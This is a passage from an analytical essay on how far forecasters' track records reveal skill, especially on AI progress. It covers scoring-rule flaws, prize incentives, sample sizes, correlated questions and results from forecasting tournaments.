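Sempere and Lawsen doubt that many forecasters exploit this flaw on purpose. Users could start doing so unintentionally by treating their scores as feedback, and the crowd's early forecasts did look too high on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had reported it during the IARPA tournament, but other participants had voted not to correct it. The flaw can hardly explain why Tetlock's team won, because the improper rule shifted the comparison by roughly 10% to 20% in Sempere and Lawsen's two examples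 of exaggerated forecasts, while the superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team.

The solution is to fix the weights in advance. If the event happens after two weeks, those two weeks should still count for only 2/52 of the question, which makes 10% the best answer again. Metaculus does this by entering a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date. This confuses enough users that its help page has an entry for people who were right but got a small score. Good Judgment says that the private platform its superforecasters use also has a proper rule. But it recruits them from Good Judgment Open, and readers of scores from that site should assume that the flaw remains unless the site says otherwise. The CSET-Foretell scores that established Samotsvety's reputation came from the same software as Good Judgment Open.

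Even a proper scoring rule can't make forecasters care about a score they will receive years later. Yagudin, Sempere's teammate, forecast whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, but a "no" would take years, and by then he probably wouldn't care about his predictions on the site. If a forecaster gives a distant "no" half the weight of a prompt "yes", the forecast that maximizes their expected weighted score for a 10% event is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

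Many questions about AI, such as "Will an AI system do X by 2030?", can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with an even chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise certain to resolve "no" at the end. After a week, a forecaster who said 99% to all ten would have been right on all of the questions that had resolved, five on average. Metaculus still counts questions that resolve early toward the five-year ranking it first assigned them to, so forecasters earn no early medal for them. A personal log has no such protection, so a person who always expects fast progress will look better than they should until the deadlines pass.

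### Prizes and titles

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but this may not give them the best chance of finishing in the top three. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions about quantities, in which one entrant knew the exact probability of every outcome and 30 others made errors. When the perfect forecaster answered honestly, they reached the top three only 13.46% of the time, compared with 9.7% if places had been drawn by lot. Misreporting one answer raised their chance to 16.2%, and misreporting two raised it to 17.3%. Misreporting made them less accurate on average but made their score more variable, which helped because only a top-three finish counted.

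Honest forecasters did worse in a second simulation, which had ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled forecasters answered 0% or 100% at random on whichever question was closest to 50%, and they reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled group, whose wild guesses were sometimes right.

Titles such as superforecaster and Metaculus Pro work like prizes. Forecasters must clear a threshold to earn one, so they have a reason to gamble if honest forecasting would leave them just short. They can also enter several contests and advertise the best result. One proposed remedy is to keep winners anonymous, which would work, but winners could not then use the result as a credential.

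A less drastic remedy is to ask more questions. In the first simulation, the gain from distorting a single answer fell sharply after about ten questions. Another is to replace fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) presents contest designs that keep honest reporting worthwhile, and extends them to ranking forecasters and choosing which one to hire.

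Since 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each entrant's total Peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, but in a short tournament it still rewards gambling. Suppose an entrant could score 100 points by forecasting honestly, or gamble on an equal chance of 0 or 200. Both options average 100 points, but the average square is 10,000 for honest forecasting and 20,000 for the gamble, so gambling roughly doubles the expected prize. Medals also still depend on rank, with gold for the top 1%.

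Competition also gives forecasters a reason not to share what they know, because rivals can use it. Eight of the top ten Metaculus forecasters in 2021 commented on fewer than a fifth of the questions they answered. The organizers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress had to start requiring comments. Metaculus's separate ranking for comments now gives forecasters some reason to share.

### How many questions it takes

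Luck would obscure skill in these records even if every scoring rule were proper and every forecaster honest. Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%, and Ann always says 70% while Bob always says 60%. When an event happens, Ann scores 0.09 and Bob 0.16, so she gains 0.07 on him. When it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and he 0.36, so she loses 0.13. Her average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 a question.

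Her expected lead of 0.01 per question is small compared with how much the lead varies from question to question. On any one question, it takes one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The standard error of her average lead is 0.092 divided by the square root of the number of questions. The two of them must therefore answer about 336 independent questions before her expected lead equals two standard errors, a common bar for ruling out luck, and even then she has only an even chance of clearing it. Bob is ahead 22% of the time after 50 questions, about the length of a Metaculus Cup, and 12% of the time after the 100 that Good Judgment requires of candidates.

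Bigger differences between forecasts take fewer questions to detect. If Bob said 50%, 84 questions would be enough, but if he said 65%, it would take 1,344. The RAND archive holds 298 scored questions from seven seasons. If Ann and Bob had answered all of them, and the questions were independent, she would have met the threshold about 45% of the time.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* gives examples from a 2024 contest between bots. One bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with its professional forecasters on questions both had answered. This was partly because the bot lost 383 points on a question the professionals hadn't answered, where it gave the eventual winner of a K-pop award a 1% chance. Comparing forecasters only on shared questions is fairer, but it leaves fewer questions to compare. *AI forecasting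 in 2026* lists the results of later rounds. At the end of 2024 the professionals led a team of the best bots by 8.9 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from an 18.8-point lead to a 1-point deficit.

### AI questions count for fewer

The figure of 336 assumes independent questions, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within months, and company revenue soon after. Lifland missed on both MATH and MMLU largely because he misjudged how fast language models would improve, so the two scores mostly count the same mistake.

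Even weak correlations between questions can greatly reduce the information in a track record. If the results of every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.1, n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. Fifty questions count as eight or nine, and no number of questions can count as more than ten. Correlations between real AI questions vary, and a record that spans chips, regulation and benchmarks will carry more information than this, though a record of fifty benchmark questions from a single year might not.

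In the 2024 contest, Metaculus reduced the weight of linked questions, giving each of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions on whether a model will pass 50%, 60% and 70% on the same exam would together count as one and a half questions, and 64 linked questions would count as about six. When Metaculus applied the weights, one bot with more than 100 forecasts fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus concedes that reasonable people could choose different weights. It now uses weights in tournaments, but not in the formulas for its site-wide accuracy medals.

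Independent AI questions are scarce and often slow to resolve, so it would help to score forecasts before the outcome is known. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al.) proposes scoring them immediately against a proxy for the outcome. On data from a large geopolitical tournament, this method was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. However, the obvious proxy is the crowd's forecast, which would give a bad score to a lone forecaster who is right about AI when the crowd is wrong.

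### Profit

Manifold measures skill by trading profit, which avoids some of these problems. Traders can't make money by copying the market price. But profit depends on several things besides accuracy.

Profits on a prediction market depend on capital, speed and choice of market as well as forecasting skill. Suppose a share costs 50 units and pays 100 if an event happens, and a trader rightly puts the chance at 60%. The expected return is 20%, so a trader with 100 units expects to make 20 and one with 10,000 expects to make 2,000, provided their buying doesn't move the price. Speed matters because the first person to trade on a news story takes most of the profit, while someone who reached the same view a week earlier but was asleep when the story broke gets nothing. Choice of market may matter most, because a mediocre forecaster who looks for neglected, badly priced markets can out-earn an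 excellent one who trades where the price is already good. For example, Lifland's profits from matching basketball markets to real-money odds depended more on alertness than on insight into basketball.

For people forecasting AI, the main difficulty with measuring skill by profit is the time markets take to resolve. A 20% return is excellent if the market resolves next week, but over ten years it is less than 2% a year, and the trader can't use the money elsewhere in the meantime. *Forecasting rules and their flaws* notes that profit discourages long-term forecasts for this reason, and that if a site lends traders money to compensate, their results depend heavily on the terms of the loan. Dividing profit by the amount staked would remove the advantage of having more capital, but not the other advantages. A trader who wants credit for accuracy would do better to record a probability with each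 trade and score those probabilities separately.

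## Tournament data: whether a good record predicts accuracy about AI

### How well past scores predict later ones

A record is useful as a credential only if people who scored well in the past go on scoring well, as they do on short questions about world politics. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered only about 15 questions each on average. The two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions, which were spread across two years.

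Skill also carried over from one kind of question to another. People who did well on questions about one region tended to do well on questions about others, and the same was true of shorter and longer questions. But the average question stayed open for only 109 days, and none for more than 418.

Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein used data from the same project to measure how fast this consistency fades. When they split each forecaster's questions into two random halves, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Forecasters' ranks correlated less from one season to the next, at 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another. With a correlation of 0.44, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average one year should expect to finish about 0.9 above it the next. Rankings by profit in the project's prediction markets were less stable, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18.

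Superforecasters appear to have done better than this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) cites two figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*: a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status after a year. However, the project put its top performers into elite teams, a strategy that *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* credits with winning the tournament. Mellers and her co-authors found that ordinary forecasters were also more accurate in teams than alone. Teammates may therefore account for some of the superforecasters' consistency, and an employer who hires one to work alone should expect a bit less.

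Using a general record to judge someone's views on AI also assumes that skill carries over between subjects. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, calibration inside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. This modest correlation is consistent with Lifland's results, which were more ordinary on AI than on other subjects.

### A one-hour test

Building a record takes months, so Himmelstein and others at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a test that takes an hour. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes items in which people forecast a quantity by giving five increasing numbers, which together show how likely they think different values are.

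If the result holds up, many employers could use the test instead of a long record. They could also watch candidates take it to make sure a bot isn't doing the work. But its designers can only have checked it against questions that have already resolved, so it is no better than an ordinary record as evidence of how well someone forecasts the distant future.

Atanasov and Himmelstein rate past accuracy as the most valuable sign of skill for a company whose questions resolve within months. For a public tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting up to a hundred years, they rate its value as low because too few questions resolve early on.

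### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already held a tournament much like that one. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

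| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by much more. By Bayes' rule, this favours the experts by a factor of somewhere between about 3 and 65, probably nearer to 3. The factor would be about 65 if these were four independent yes-or-no questions, each favouring the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. But the questions are far from independent, and if they amount to a single question, the factor is about 3.

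The experts and superforecasters were still about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason is that the experts also expected faster change in climate technology, and it didn't happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Because expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, the overall scores give little indication of whom to trust on AI.

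Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well overall because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. It can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even further than the participants expected. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

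The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile. Being a superforecaster or an expert was clearly associated with greater accuracy, although the results gave no reason to prefer one group over the other.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, because nobody will know for decades how accurate the long-range estimates were.

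The more accurate participants did not lean towards either high or low estimates of risk, so their scores give no reason to prefer one or the other. This finding is tentative, since 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and everyone in the comparison was fairly skilled to begin with. The more accurate participants may still have been closer to the truth about the risk. Suppose the right estimate is 5%, and good forecasters all say between 4% and 6% while bad ones scatter widely, half of them too low and half too high. Accuracy would then have no correlation with the size of the estimate, although the good forecasters were much nearer the truth.

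Waiting until 2100 may not help much either. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. The questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

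### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey by the website AI Digest tested people's views of AI more directly. Cotra made her 2025 forecasts for this survey and came third out of 421 people. Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. People who think such machines are close might forecast the next year of AI better than others if they are right, and worse if they are wrong.

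Neither camp clearly outperformed the other when Epoch AI compared them on five benchmarks related to AI research. Those who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, on a score where higher is better and individual results ran from about −6 to 2. If the camps were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

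The camps were similarly accurate, even though those with earlier dates tended to expect higher benchmark scores. The results didn't consistently favour either camp. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (88% against an actual 80.9%), and too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%).

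Benchmark forecasts may also fail to reveal disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive. Some people expect it to take decades because they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to it, but they may still predict high scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree about how good a guide the scores are. Revenue forecasts might distinguish these views better, but the comparison left revenue out. The median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure, much like Cotra's.

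The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The caveat is warranted because respondents with later dates did just as well on the benchmarks, so the same argument would support their dates too.

The survey has other limits as a test. It covered a single year, and 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so it included very few sceptics. Ranks also depended on when people answered, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher on some benchmarks, while the survey was open. Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement.

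### Habits that suit short questions

Forecasters might even learn the wrong lessons from short-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, which they can't do with questions that take decades to resolve. From short-term questions they pick up habits that work over a few months, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. That habit could mislead them badly over decades, and they may not know where their intuition came from.

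Sempere also observes that groups with excellent records disagree about AI. His own group, Samotsvety, expected relatively dramatic change, while the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected much less. Readers therefore can't choose between these forecasts just by looking for a good track record.

His most troubling example involves rare catastrophes. Suppose a disaster such as a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year, and another always says 0%. In each quiet year the first has a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004, and the second has none. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so after a decade the second forecaster will probably have the better Brier score. The first is more likely than not to be ahead only after about 34 years.

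Sempere says that the honest forecaster will have the poorer record when the disaster arrives, after 50 years on average. This is true only until someone scores the disaster itself. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the honest forecaster, who gave it a 2% chance each year, has squared errors that add up to 49 × 0.0004 + 0.98², or 0.98. The other forecaster, who called the disaster impossible, has a total of 1.00. The honest forecaster comes out ahead, but by so little that a reader would hardly notice, despite how different the forecasts were.

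If a catastrophe happened, a logarithmic score would clearly separate a forecaster who had said 2% from one who had said 0%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is about 3.9 for the first forecaster and infinite for the second. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends this kind of scoring for catastrophes. It discourages people from saying 0%, but it can't identify the better forecaster in the years before a catastrophe, when the one who says 0% still leads, and nobody could correct the scores after human extinction.

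### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's earlier study gives some support to Jotto999's view that good calibration over three years should carry over to thirty. Forecasters' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on longer-term ones, although most of the questions resolved within five years.

The 2023 study extends the range to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The answers were known by 2022.

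On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that always predicted the rate at which such changes turned out to happen. A smaller share of their alarms were false. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

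This is evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, which Tetlock himself had doubted in 2015. But it is weak support for using track records, because the study mainly compares specialists with non-specialists, not people with good and bad past scores. It was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and his co-authors chose things that change slowly so that forecasters would have some chance of success, whereas AI has been changing quickly.

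The study also points to a skill that short-term questions hardly test: adjusting a probability for a longer period. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more didn't raise their estimates enough as the period lengthened. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct adjustment.

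The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists gave it 11% within 25 years and non-specialists 18%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the longer periods, which nobody can score yet, at 29% and 30% by 2047 and 40% and 42% by 2097. Knowing which group had the better record therefore makes almost no difference to these longer-range estimates.
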